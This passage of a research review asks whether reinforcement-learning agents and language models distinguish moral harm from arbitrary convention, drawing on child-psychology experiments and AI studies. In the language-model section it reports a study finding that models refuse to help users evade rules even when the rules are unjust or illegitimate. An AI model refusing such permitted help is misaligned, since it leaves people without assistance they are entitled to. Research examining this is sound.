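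In a more realistic version, the partner showed its state through an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's energy. Both agents had the same network, so the agent could learn from its own expressions which energy level went with which numbers, and apply this to its partner.

| What the agent had | Average survival of the pair |
|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's state only | About 350 steps |
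| A share in the partner's drive only | About 2,150 steps |
| Both | About 2,600 to 2,800 steps |

These figures are for agents that had learned to read expressions. Agents that saw the partner's need but had no stake in its welfare did not learn to help. In a simpler food-sharing game, agents with only a share in the partner's drive passed food often but indiscriminately, while those that could also see the partner's state passed it more selectively when the partner was hungry.

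Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the contrast in a small hand-built agent that chooses between eating food and passing it to its partner. The agent adds its partner's distress, multiplied by a weight λ, to its own. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. It passes the food only if λ exceeds about 0.91. Passing the food is a sacrifice, because it leaves the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79.

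Sanyal acknowledges that setting λ to zero removes the only way the partner's state could affect the agent's choice. The failure to help is therefore built into the design and doesn't show that observation could never lead to help in richer systems. If victims retaliated, for example, an agent might learn that distress in others predicts trouble for itself, and would then respond to distress as it does to the threat of a fine.

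### Concern for others and reluctance to harm them

Giving an agent a stake in its partner's welfare differs from making it reluctant to cause harm. Yoshida and Man's agents respond to a partner's hunger whether they caused it or the partner had bad luck. Turiel's example of a child who pushes another off a swing, however, depends on who did what.

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, gave an agent a different kind of stake. A tall agent can pick fruit from both trees and shrubs, while a short one can reach only the shrubs and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent cannot tell the colours apart, so the short agent has to show what it needs by reaching for a fruit and failing. The tall agent's reward is

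$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde{r}_{\text{tall}} - \tilde{r}_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

The symbol $\tilde{r}$ stands for a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The tall agent loses reward whenever it is ahead, so it can reduce this loss by helping, but also by eating less itself.

The experimenters then widened a desert between the red and the yellow fruit, so that the tall agent had to give up more eating time to help. With β at 0.75, the agent kept up its helping more than with β at 0.5. With β at 0.25, it stopped helping altogether once the desert was wider. Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about moral cognition, because an agent that keeps helping may just be inflexible, and they did not test whether the same agents also persisted in morally neutral tasks as they lost more reward by doing so.

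The formula that Richens and colleagues propose comes closer to a reluctance to harm. It subtracts only those losses that the agent's own act causes:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

*U* measures how well things turn out for the person affected, *h* is the counterfactual harm, and λ now sets how strongly the agent avoids causing it. Their example is an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that avoids only variable outcomes never chooses the trade and, if cautious enough, cancels the investment. It treats market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that avoids causing harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

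Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any objective based only on actions and observed outcomes will favour needlessly harmful acts after some change to the environment. An agent in an experiment could therefore learn to avoid theft in one orchard without learning to avoid harm in general.

If a designer writes either kind of term into the reward, any special treatment the agents give to harm comes at least partly from the designer. A visible sign of distress with no reward attached leaves more for the agents to learn, although Yoshida and Man's results suggest they may learn nothing from it.

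### Losses that nobody feels

After training stops, an agent may no longer receive any reward. If such an agent loses 35 points, its score in the experimenters' records falls, but nothing about the agent has to change.

The size of a loss is also partly arbitrary. If a designer multiplied all of B's rewards by ten, B's best policy would stay the same, but every harm to B would be ten times as large. So comparing A's losses with B's makes sense only if the designer has put both on the same scale.

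Some philosophers define harm without this kind of comparison. Richens and colleagues cite Harman, who defines harming someone as causing a bad state such as pain, disease or disability. They object that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize harms her, even though she is still rich. But harm on Harman's account involves a lasting effect on the victim, which a lost point lacks.

Designers can add such an effect. In another of Yoshida and Man's games, both agents roam a field, and one whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. Random accidents also immobilize agents. Each agent can see whether the other is able to move. This kind of injury limits what the victim can do next, and others can notice it, but it is not evidence that the victim feels anything.

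Lasting injury could also help distinguish harm from punishment, as long as punishers can only take points. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, however, the punishing beam froze its target for 25 steps, so an agent trained in them might learn to associate an immobile neighbour with a broken rule.

### Wrongs without a loss, and the case for the proxy

Turiel also counted injustice and violations of rights as moral matters, but neither has to lower anyone's return. If A lies to B about where the berries are, and B happens to find a better patch on the way, B gains from the lie. If A finds ten berries, keeps nine and gives B one, B is better off than with nothing, however unfair the split. An agent that trespasses in a neighbour's orchard but takes nothing also causes no loss.

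Designers can put some of these concerns into the reward, as Mao and colleagues did with unequal earnings. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes a grid world in which an agent learns to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing. But for each addition, the designer must decide in advance what counts as unfair or as a violation. Designers make fewer such decisions when they use lost reward to represent the harm done by acts such as hitting and stealing.

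Using reduced reward also has practical advantages. Experimenters can measure a loss of reward exactly, which they cannot do with a child's hurt feelings, and they can control it. For example, they could give a harmful act and a harmless one the same fine, chance of detection and gain for the offender, and vary only what happens to the victim. In a playground, a shove and a breach of the dress code differ in all of these ways.

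The proxy also doesn't rely on human descriptions of right and wrong, so experimenters can use it with agents that have never read any. They still decide which act takes points from whom, but they can swap the harmful and harmless acts between groups to rule out effects of colour or position on the map.

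## Turning Turiel's questions into tests of behaviour

An agent in the orchard cannot say whether theft would still be wrong if the others allowed it, but experimenters can allow theft and see whether the agent then steals. Most of the questions Turiel asked children can be turned into tests of this kind.

| Question for a child | Change for an agent | Behaviour that matches the moral answer |
|---|---|---|
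| Would it be wrong if the teacher said it was okay? | Stop the sanctions, or signal that the rule no longer applies | The agent returns to a harmless act but still avoids a harmful one |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country that allows it? | Move the agent to a group that punishes other acts | The same, from the first opportunity onward |
| Would it be wrong if the school had no rule about it? | Let a bystander see a harmful act that no classification scheme marks | The bystander punishes it, but does not punish a harmless unmarked act |
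| Would it have been wrong long ago? | None, because agents have no experience of other periods | None |
| Why is it wrong? | Change one feature of the act at a time | None, though the changes can show what causes the avoidance |

The tests need to compare a harmful act with a harmless one that was also penalised, because an agent that keeps avoiding everything it was ever penalised for has not distinguished between the two.

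Tests of behaviour lose some of the meaning of Turiel's questions, which asked for judgments. People often do things they consider wrong, so a child who says that hitting is wrong may still hit. An agent's avoidance of a prohibited act is therefore closer to obedience than to judgment. Punishing someone else for the act is closer to judgment, but it also depends on what the punisher gains or loses, so experimenters would do better to measure both avoidance and punishment.

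### Lifting the rule

The simplest way to lift a rule is to disable the fines and let training continue. If agents avoided theft only because of the fines, theft should return. But this is more like a school that has stopped enforcing a rule than one where the teacher gives permission.

A signal that fines are suspended comes closer to permission. Suppose the orchard has a lamp, and nobody fines any act while it is lit. Agents first learn this with several practice acts, half of them harmful, because agents trained only on harmless acts might learn that the lamp covers only those. The experimenters then introduce two new bans, one on a harmful act and one on a harmless act, and keep the lamp off until agents obey both. Then they switch off learning and light the lamp. Agents that apply the lamp to new bans should return to the harmless act at once. If they do but still avoid the harmful act,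 fear of fines cannot be the whole reason. If they avoid both, they may simply not have learned that the lamp covers new bans, so the result would not show whether harm matters to them.

The lamp also has to be reliable, because an agent has no reason to trust a lamp that was sometimes lit when fines arrived.

People can also opt out of some rules, but not the rule against hurting people. Someone solving a sudoku, for example, can announce that she would rather colour in the boxes, and the rules of sudoku then no longer apply to her. Josephs and Rakoczy (2016), in *Young children think you can opt out of social-conventional but not moral practices*, tested whether 48 three-year-olds understood this difference. Half of them learned an invented game in which players had to fold red paper and put it in a box. The other half saw an experimenter paint pictures that belonged in the box. A puppet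 then announced either that it would take part or that it would rather make snippets, and tore up the red paper or the pictures. A second task used clay, so each child could protest in up to two trials of each type.

| What the puppet did | Average protest if it had agreed to take part | Average protest if it had opted out | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule of the game | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
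| Destroyed someone else's work | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Josephs and Rakoczy conclude that for these children, opting out excused a breach of the game but not the destruction of someone's work. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each row separately and did not test whether the drop of 0.37 was larger than the drop of 0.17. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a t-value of about 0.9 for that comparison, far from significant. The children's reactions to the puppet's announcement fit the conclusion better. Some protested as soon as the puppet said it would rather make snippets out of the picture, but almost none did when it said it was leaving the game.

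Protest is also an ambiguous measure. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) point out that children in such experiments may protest for several reasons, including that somebody has disobeyed an authority. Josephs and Rakoczy argue against another simple explanation, that children protest whenever words and deeds don't match. The puppet that opted out and tore up the picture did what it had said it would do, and children still protested.

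For agents, a badge that its wearer can take off could replace the announcement. Experimenters would then measure whether the other agents keep punishing an agent without a badge.

### Moving to another group

To test generality, experimenters can train an agent in one group and move it to another that punishes different acts. The agent needs to have moved between groups with other rules before, so that it has had a chance to learn that rules vary. The new group should still punish something, or the agent may treat it as a place without rules. Only the agent's first opportunities to steal in the new group are informative, because it will eventually learn that theft goes unpunished there. The experiment then becomes another test of lifted sanctions.

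Generality also concerns whether a rule applies to outsiders. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) studied this in three-year-olds. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norm violations* (Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) reports that the children protested equally strongly against harm by members of their own group and by outsiders, but protested more against breaches of a game's rule when the offender belonged to their own group.

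Experimenters could repeat this in the orchard by sending in visitors of another colour that sometimes steal and sometimes wear hats. The residents must never have earned a reward for punishing visitors, or their behaviour would only reflect that training. If they punished visitors for stealing but not for wearing hats, they would be treating the ban on theft as the more general rule.

### Harm that no rule forbids

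Suppose agents in an orchard are rewarded for fining anyone who wears a hat. Agent B spills agent C's apples, which no classification scheme marks as an offence, so agent A would lose a point and gain nothing by fining B. If A fines B anyway, A is treating harm as an offence even though no rule forbids it.

A might fine B for two other reasons. A may have learned to fine anything unusual, so the experimenters should also include a harmless unmarked act, such as stacking apples. Or A may benefit indirectly, because a fine might stop B from spilling A's apples next. The experimenters can rule this out by giving A no apples to lose and removing B after the test.

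Hardecker and colleagues created a similar situation for 48 pairs of five-year-olds. Each pair worked with a puppet to collect ten marbles from a marble run. If they collected at least seven, they could win a reward, either for themselves or for children they didn't know at another kindergarten. The puppet then put four of the marbles in a box. If the box was open, the children could take the marbles out again, so the puppet had only played the game wrongly. If it was closed, the children lost both the marbles and the reward. The experimenter had told the children that the boxes were not part of the game but had not explicitly forbidden anyone to use them. The offence was also unfamiliar, so the children were unlikely to be repeating what adults had told them about it.

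The children protested about as often in both cases, with remarks such as "That's not how it goes". But they told the experimenter what the puppet had done only when the marbles were lost, and they were also more agitated then and tried more often to stop the puppet. Their protests, tattling and agitation did not depend on who would have received the reward, but they tried to stop the puppet more often when the reward was their own.

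The equal rates of protest suggest that researchers who record only whether a bystander agent punishes may miss a difference in how far it will travel, or how many points it will give up, to do so.

One weakness of the marble experiment is that the children could repair the harmless mistake but not the loss, which may be why they turned to an adult. In a second experiment, with 128 children, the puppet either stole a reward or sorted two objects wrongly, and the children could undo both. Five-year-olds still tattled more about the theft and were more agitated by it. Three-year-olds were not, although children of that age have distinguished the two kinds of rule in interviews. Hardecker and colleagues suggest that the younger children may not have understood who owned the reward.

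Bystanders seem to play a smaller role in everyday life. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) observed children at ten preschools and classified the violations as moral or conventional. When interviewed, children who had witnessed the same events agreed with this classification in 83 percent of cases. Their preliminary 1976 report covers 98 of the events, from four of the schools. In these events, a child responded to 82.5 percent of the moral violations, and that child was nearly always the victim. Only an adult responded to 46 of the 50 conventional violations.

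This pattern fits Turiel's theory that children learn about harm from its victims and about conventions from adults. It offers little support for the idea that uninvolved children regularly punish harm. The children in the marble experiment may have spoken up because the victims were not there to do so.

### Reasons, arousal and intentions

A child can explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts. An agent without language can't give a reason, but experimenters can find out what causes it to avoid an action. They could switch off fines and let agent A take apples from three stores: one whose owner would lose them, one whose owner would receive replacements at once, and one without an owner. If A avoids only the store whose owner would lose apples, it is probably responding to the loss. If A avoids both stores that have owners, it may be responding to ownership or just to another agent's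 presence.

A cause is different from a justification, and the reasons people give for their judgments may not be what caused them. Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that moral judgments come mainly from quick emotional reactions, and that people mostly find their reasons afterwards. If he was right, changing one feature at a time would also be a useful check on the reasons children give.

Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, looked for a reaction that doesn't require words or deliberate action. They showed videos to 66 children aged three and four and to 64 students. Everyone saw the same ending, in which a woman reached for a drawing or a clay sculpture in front of another woman and began to destroy it with her hands. Some viewers had been told that the piece belonged to the other woman. The rest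 had been told that it belonged to nobody and that the rules of a game required players to tear or squash with a tool, not their hands.

The viewers' pupils widened by an average of 0.10 millimetres at the moral violation and 0.01 millimetres at the conventional one, with no significant difference between age groups. They also looked at the victim for 17 percent of the scene, compared with 15 percent for the bystander in the game version. Pupils can widen from emotional arousal, but also from mental effort.

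Another problem is that the study compared different moments in the scene. The moral violation began when the woman touched the other's work, and the conventional one began 12 seconds later, when she started to destroy it without the tool. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish realized this only after designing the study. They found no difference between the two violations in a slower measure of arousal taken afterwards. Viewers also did not give fewer flowers to the woman who had destroyed someone else's work than to the one who had broken the game's rule.

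The nearest equivalent in an agent may be its network's estimate of future reward. Experimenters could check whether this estimate drops when the agent sees another agent lose apples. But it might drop only because a nearby thief could rob the agent next, so a drop would be an even more ambiguous sign of concern than a wide pupil.

A fair comparison between children and agents requires a measure that works for both. Mao and colleagues' test measures whether helpful behaviour persists as it requires more sacrifice, and they designed it for use with people as well. It would combine well with lifting sanctions. After removing the punishment for a forbidden act, experimenters could raise the reward for it step by step and record the reward at which an agent or a child returns to it.

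Intention is harder to compare. Human moral judgments often depend on whether somebody meant to do harm, and a learned policy may contain nothing that corresponds to an intention. Josephs and Rakoczy describe an earlier experiment in which preschoolers stopped protesting about a harmful act if a physical constraint had left the offender no choice, but still protested about an equivalent breach of convention. Researchers could imitate this by sometimes overriding an agent's chosen move to make it steal, and letting bystanders see the override. If bystanders punished involuntary theft less, they would be responding to whether the thief's own policy had selected the act. That covers only part of what people mean by intention, which also includes knowing that the victim will suffer.

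### A design with invented numbers

The following design tests authority independence by disabling the fines. All of its numbers are invented.

An orchard has a red switch and a blue switch, and an agent earns 1 point for pressing either. Pressing the red switch also destroys two apples in another agent's store, while pressing the blue switch affects nobody else. The group fines agents 3 points for pressing either switch, with the same probability and delay for both. In half of the populations, the blue switch destroys the apples instead.

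The experimenters train 20 populations until agents rarely press either switch. They then make two copies of each population and let both keep learning, one with fines and one without. Later, they measure avoidance, the percentage of chances to press a switch that agents pass up.

| Avoidance (invented) | Harmful switch | Harmless switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fines continue | 95% | 95% |
| Fines stop | 65% | 15% |
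| Drop | 30 points | 80 points |

The result of interest is the difference between the two drops:

$$D = \left(A^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmless}} - A^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmless}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmful}} - A^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}}\right) = 80 - 30 = 50$$

*A* stands for avoidance, with fines on or off. Here avoidance was equal while fines continued, so *D* is the difference in avoidance after they stopped, 65 − 15 = 50. Each population has one value of *D*.

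If agents had avoided both switches only because of the fines, avoidance would have dropped to 15 percent for both and *D* would be zero. *D* would also be zero if agents kept avoiding both switches 90 percent of the time, so persistent avoidance alone does not show that they distinguish harm from convention. The copies that still receive fines show how much avoidance would have changed anyway with more training. This comparison is an advantage over research on children, since researchers cannot raise the same child twice under different rules.

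Testing further populations that never had fines would help explain a positive result. If those agents avoided the harmful switch only 15 percent of the time, harm alone would not have been enough to deter them, and learning under fines must have had an effect that outlasted the fines. If they avoided it 65 percent of the time, the fines would have had no lasting effect, and the experimenters would have to look for another cause, perhaps the reward they had given the agents.

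### Other ways to get the same result

An agent that avoids a switch doesn't find out that the fines have stopped, so its avoidance can last for a long time. Suppose that an agent keeps an estimate *Q* of what pressing a switch is worth, and that each press moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. If it has a 90 percent chance of an immediate 3-point fine, its estimate settles around 1 − 2.7, or −1.7. Once the fines stop, every press earns 1 point, and after *n* presses the estimate is

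$$Q_n = 1 - 2.7 \times 0.9^n$$

This becomes positive on the tenth press. If the agent tries the switch only by chance, once in 100 opportunities, it needs about 1,000 opportunities to unlearn its avoidance. An experimenter who measured sooner would find the agent avoiding both switches, and might wrongly conclude that it treated both rules as moral.

Slow unlearning is more misleading when past punishment was unequal. If the group had fined the harmful act 6 points instead of 3, the estimate would start at −4.4, and the agent would need 17 presses, or about 1,700 opportunities, to stop avoiding that switch. Between 1,000 and 1,700 opportunities after the fines stopped, it would press the harmless switch and avoid the harmful one. This would look like the moral pattern, but the agent would have learned only from its own gains and fines. Experimenters should therefore keep measuring until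 avoidance of both switches has levelled off.

Researchers can also equalize the fines by using scripted punishers, but then they are no longer studying a norm that the agents themselves enforce.

Unequal punishment is also a problem in research on children. In Nucci and Turiel's preliminary data, adults responded to moral and conventional violations with almost the same average intensity (1.42 and 1.45 on their scale). But they mostly gave commands or requests after conventional violations, and usually talked about the victim's injury or feelings after moral ones. Tone of voice may also differ. Dahl and Tran report in *Vocal Tones Influence Young Children's Responses to Prohibitions* (2016) that most preschoolers guessed that a firm, stern voice was a reaction to a moral violation.

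Delaying a fine has a similar effect to reducing it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 3-point fine that comes five steps after the act counts as only about 1.8 points. A victim is often close to the offender and may respond at once, while a breach of a dress code can go unnoticed for some time. Agents would then have a stronger reason to avoid the harmful act, even if the fines were equal. Experimenters can prevent this by using the same delay for both acts.

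Victims may also retaliate. In Nucci and Turiel's preliminary data, children who responded to a moral violation did so physically about a third of the time, for example by hitting the offender. An agent that loses apples could similarly learn to destroy the offender's apples. Disabling the fines would not stop this, so agents would still have a prudential reason to avoid the harmful act. To rule this out, the experimenters must prevent the victim from telling who caused its loss, while still letting the offender see that loss. Retaliation during training also adds to the past punishment for the harmful act, so the experimenters must either prevent it from the start or raise the fines for the harmless act to match.

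The remaining difficulty is seriousness, because the rules a group enforces most strongly may last longest, whatever they forbid. Experimenters can test this by reversing the usual order and fining the harmless act twice as heavily as the harmful one. If agents still returned to the harmless act sooner after the fines stopped, heavier past punishment could not explain the difference, because it would have made them avoid that act for longer.

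## What existing results say about whether agents separate harm from convention

A test with two switches, one harmful and one harmless, would be enough to show whether agents separate harm from convention, but researchers do not seem to have run one. One search of the preprint server arXiv found no reinforcement-learning experiments that compare a rule against harm with an arbitrary rule, and another found none on whether agents keep obeying after sanctions end. Such a test may still exist, because two searches can easily miss a study, especially one that appeared only in a journal. The nearest results come from experiments with other aims.

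### The berry agents without punishment

In Köster and colleagues' experiment, agents trained under both taboos still avoided both berries when no other agents were there to punish them. But the experimenters had switched off learning for that test, so the agents could only repeat what they had already learned. Because they avoided both berries, the test gives no sign that they treated the two rules differently.

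Köster and colleagues did not stop the punishment and let learning continue, so we can only infer what would happen if they had. Agents should slowly stop avoiding teal berries, because an agent that ate one by chance would gain 4 points and lose nothing. They would probably stop avoiding pink berries too, because agents without taboos never learned to connect those berries with the later loss.

An agent that has long been free of poison might notice that loss more easily, though. Suppose that agents eat a berry every ten steps and that all 24 colours are equally common. An agent without taboos then eats about four pink berries in a 1,000-step episode, and only the first does any damage. The damage comes to about 11.5 points after discounting, an average of less than 3 points per pink berry. An agent that eats only one pink berry, by accident, loses the full 11.5 points from it, so the berry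 looks much worse.

This advantage may not be enough. The agents without taboos also began every episode free of poison, and they did not learn what the first pink berry did, even after a million episodes. The training method would still separate the berry from its first effect. If avoidance began to fade, agents would also eat more pink berries, and the average loss per berry would shrink again. It seems more likely that both avoidances would fade. If only the avoidance of teal berries faded, the agents would have shown prudence rather than concern for others.

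Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have even less reason to keep a rule against harm, because they earn a bonus for punishing what their group punishes. If the group stopped punishing free riders and the classifiers kept learning, the agents should gradually lose their reason to punish free riders.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment on how persistently a language model follows a learned rule, but reports no results from it. The model would first learn a rule of conduct that conflicts with its assigned task. It would then receive further training in a sandbox, and the experimenters would count the exposures needed to reverse its tendency to obey. If they tested a rule against harm and an arbitrary rule, and enforced both equally, they could compare how quickly the model unlearned each.

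### Helping at a price

Mao and colleagues asked whether agents keep helping when helping requires a greater sacrifice. They compare this with judging whether someone volunteers at a charity for its cause or to impress a date who works there. If she quits as soon as the date goes to work elsewhere, she probably wasn't there for the charity. If she stays through longer and longer shifts, her motive seems better, unless she is just slow to change her habits.

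They therefore set two conditions for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another. When the behaviour is morally relevant, the first agent should respond less than the second to an increase in the sacrifice required. When the behaviour is morally neutral, the first agent should still respond to such an increase. The method resembles experiments in which an animal has to perform more and more actions for each reward, and the point at which it gives up measures how strongly it wants the reward.

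In the game with the tall and the short agent, Mao and colleagues counted a helping event when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked the fruit and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it. The desert between the two kinds of fruit was 0 to 15 squares wide during training and up to 20 squares wide in the tests, where nearly all the widths were new to the agents. The agents' networks no longer changed during the tests, but the agents had a memory that let them adjust to the width they encountered.

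The experimenters trained three tall agents, and the more reward an agent lost for being ahead of the short one, the better its helping held up as the desert grew. The formula for the reward, in which β sets the size of that loss, goes a long way towards explaining this. Suppose that the short agent eats a fruit worth 1 point. Its running total rises by 1, and this increase then shrinks by 2.5 percent per step. If the tall agent stays ahead throughout, and we ignore discounting, one act of helping saves it

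$$\beta\,(1 + 0.975 + 0.975^2 + \dots) = 40\,\beta$$

points. This is 30 points with β at 0.75, 20 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.25, so an agent with a larger β has reason to cross a wider desert. The experiment mainly confirms that agents with a stronger built-in concern will give up more to help. With only one tall agent for each value of β, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

Mao and colleagues did not test the second condition and doubt that their agents would meet it. If experimenters removed the short agent, the tall one would probably not understand that anything relevant had changed.

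Even an agent that met both conditions would not have shown authority independence. A monk might keep a vow of silence at great personal sacrifice, then start talking as soon as his abbot releases him. A hungry person might steal bread and still think that theft is wrong. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far people value a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. According to the paper, people can value ritual norms for their own sake too. Mao and colleagues' game also has no rule about helping, and nobody punishes the tall agent for walking past, so there is nothing for an authority to suspend.

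### Concern that the designer supplies

A designer can produce a moral–conventional split by giving agents a stake in one another's welfare. In the earlier example of the red and blue switches, with its 1-point reward, 3-point fine and two destroyed apples, the designer now subtracts a fraction *w* of other agents' losses from the agent's own reward. If *p* is the probability of a fine, the switches have the following values.

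| Switch | Value with fines | Value without fines |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 − 2*w* − 3*p* | 1 − 2*w* |
| Harmless | 1 − 3*p* | 1 |

If *w* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.9, the agent should avoid both switches while the fines last. Once the fines stop, the harmless switch is worth 1 point and the harmful one −0.2, so the agent should return only to the harmless one. This pattern would match the answers Turiel's theory predicts for children.

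This would show that concern for others is enough to produce the distinction, and that a history of equal fines does not erase it. It would not show that agents can acquire the distinction from sanctions, because the difference between the two switches disappears when *w* is zero. To show that the concern had emerged, experimenters would need to start with agents whose rewards contained no term for concern for others, and find that they came to avoid the harmful switch for some reason other than fines or retaliation.

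Built-in concern also does more to explain why agents avoid harming others than why they condemn those who do. An agent with *w* = 0.6 that fines an offender 3 points loses 1.8 points through its concern for the offender, on top of whatever it gives up to impose the fine. Unless the fine prevents further harm, a more compassionate agent is therefore more reluctant to punish, even when the act was harmful. A child who protests when somebody hits a classmate seems to have more than this kind of concern.

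Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead gave their agents a dislike of breaking rules, which sustains both arbitrary and useful rules without sanctions. The motive a designer chooses can therefore affect which rules agents still follow after punishment ends.

Much other research on moral agents also leaves the distinction to the designer. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that researchers typically stipulate which norms are moral and then call an agent's behaviour moral if it complies with them. The agents in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) are programmed with separate modules for norms and ethics. *MoralityGym* (2026) scores agents on norms such as minimizing harm to humans, animals or robots in variations on the trolley problem. All the norms it lists for these scenarios concern harm, so its scores cannot show whether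 an agent treats conventions differently.

### What language models call wrong

Experimenters can put Turiel's questions to a language model in words, but three searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no study in which researchers asked a model whether a harmful act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Researchers have mostly asked models how wrong an act is.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, ran an early test of Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of behaviour. Delphi did poorly, calling 11 of 16 merely unconventional acts "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People had rated such acts 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

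Later models do much better on similar examples. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six companies rate 116 scenarios on the same scale. Most rated breaches of social norms at about 0 on average, but the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did.

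These ratings separate cruelty from eccentricity, which is not quite the moral–conventional distinction. One of the social-norm scenarios describes someone who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one. That breaks no enforced rule, unlike wearing pajamas to a school that forbids it. A rating of 0 for the phone means the model rated it as not wrong at all, but doesn't show how the model would rate the pajamas before and after the school dropped its rule.

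Other studies come close to the distinction without testing it. *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023) adapted twelve experiments from child psychology for LaMDA, a Google language model. LaMDA scored 4.33 out of 5 on social and moral understanding, its best area, and 5 out of 5 on a task that tests whether it prefers helpful characters to obstructive ones. None of the twelve experiments compared moral with conventional rules. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used both moral and conventional violations. GPT-4 was asked to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and 286 American adults rated the explanations. The study did not test whether GPT-4's own judgments depended on a rule.

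*Blind Refusal* (2026) varies the authority behind a rule. In its 1,290 test cases, users ask for help evading a rule, and some of the rules come from a body that seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction. The paper reports that language models refuse to help even when the rule is unjust, absurd or illegitimate. This suggests that a model may defer to a rule regardless of who made it. But a model can also refuse because its developer trained it to be cautious, without judging that breaking the rule would be wrong.

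Researchers who put Turiel's questions to language models will need to vary the wording. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on such models, reports that the models' scores on a moral reasoning test based on Kohlberg's theory drop substantially when the language or the prompt changes.

### Inside the models

A model's internal activity might contain a distinction that does not appear in its ratings. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such a distinction in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They studied five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and used breaches of social norms as a control, citing Turiel's theory. For each concern, they averaged a model's activity over about 200 scenarios and subtracted its average activity on contrasting ones.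 This gave a direction in the space of possible activity, along which they could place Reddit posts that people had already labelled.

In all seven models that had not been fine-tuned, all five directions separated moral posts from the social-norm baseline. The separation was weak in some cases, and the researchers report only that a moral post scored higher than a baseline post more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Pushing the network's activity along a direction also changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases. Since the separation appeared before fine-tuning, the models must have learned it from human text. Yu and colleagues built their scenarios from the same collection that Kirgis used, so their baseline may also consist largely of odd behaviour that breaks no enforced rule.

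Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used better controls. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens (words or parts of words). Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, which left 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 that involved no judgment of conduct. They then had 14 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, complete each phrase after "is morally" or just "is", and compared the probabilities of words such as "good" and "wrong".

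One study tested whether a model uses the same internal components to judge a theft as to judge a rude remark. In each model, the researchers had already picked out ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that had a large effect on moral answers. To measure a head's effect on a new pair of phrases, they copied its output on the better phrase into the model's run on the worse one and recorded how far the answer moved. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the word "morally" and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. Results were similar when moral pairs were compared with each other kind of norm separately, including etiquette.

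Disabling the ten heads weakened both kinds of judgment. The figures are medians across the models.

| Prompt ends in | Preference lost, moral pairs | Preference lost, other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| "is" | 18% | 21% |

The models still carry information about which norm applies. When they completed "is a matter of" with a word for one of the five standards, they agreed with the human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Liga and colleagues also removed a direction linked to moral words from each of the eight smallest models. In seven of them, this weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11 percent and other judgments less or not at all. The models thus seem to judge all these acts in largely the same way, with a small adjustment for moral ones.

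Liga and colleagues also compared moral with prudential rules, a comparison missing from the berry experiment. They wrote 23 sets of phrases that differ only in who is at risk, for example driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. They tested each of the 14 models with two prompts. The model judged the risk to others more severely in 11 of these 28 combinations, and the risk to oneself more severely in none. This is some evidence that the models' answers depend on who gets hurt, although three other language models, not people, checked the phrases.

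The same study gives a reason for caution about searches for "moral" activity inside a network. Many features that had seemed to mark moral content responded mainly to the word "morally". When both phrases ended in "is morally", these features were at least 70 percent as active for a phrase about a good harvest as for a moral phrase.

Turiel's distinction concerns how judgments respond to permission, so a shared mechanism for judging acts good or bad does not count against it. Because Liga and colleagues did not vary whether an authority allowed the act, their results do not show whether permission would change a model's judgment of a rude remark more than its judgment of a theft.

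## Theories on which every norm is a learned convention

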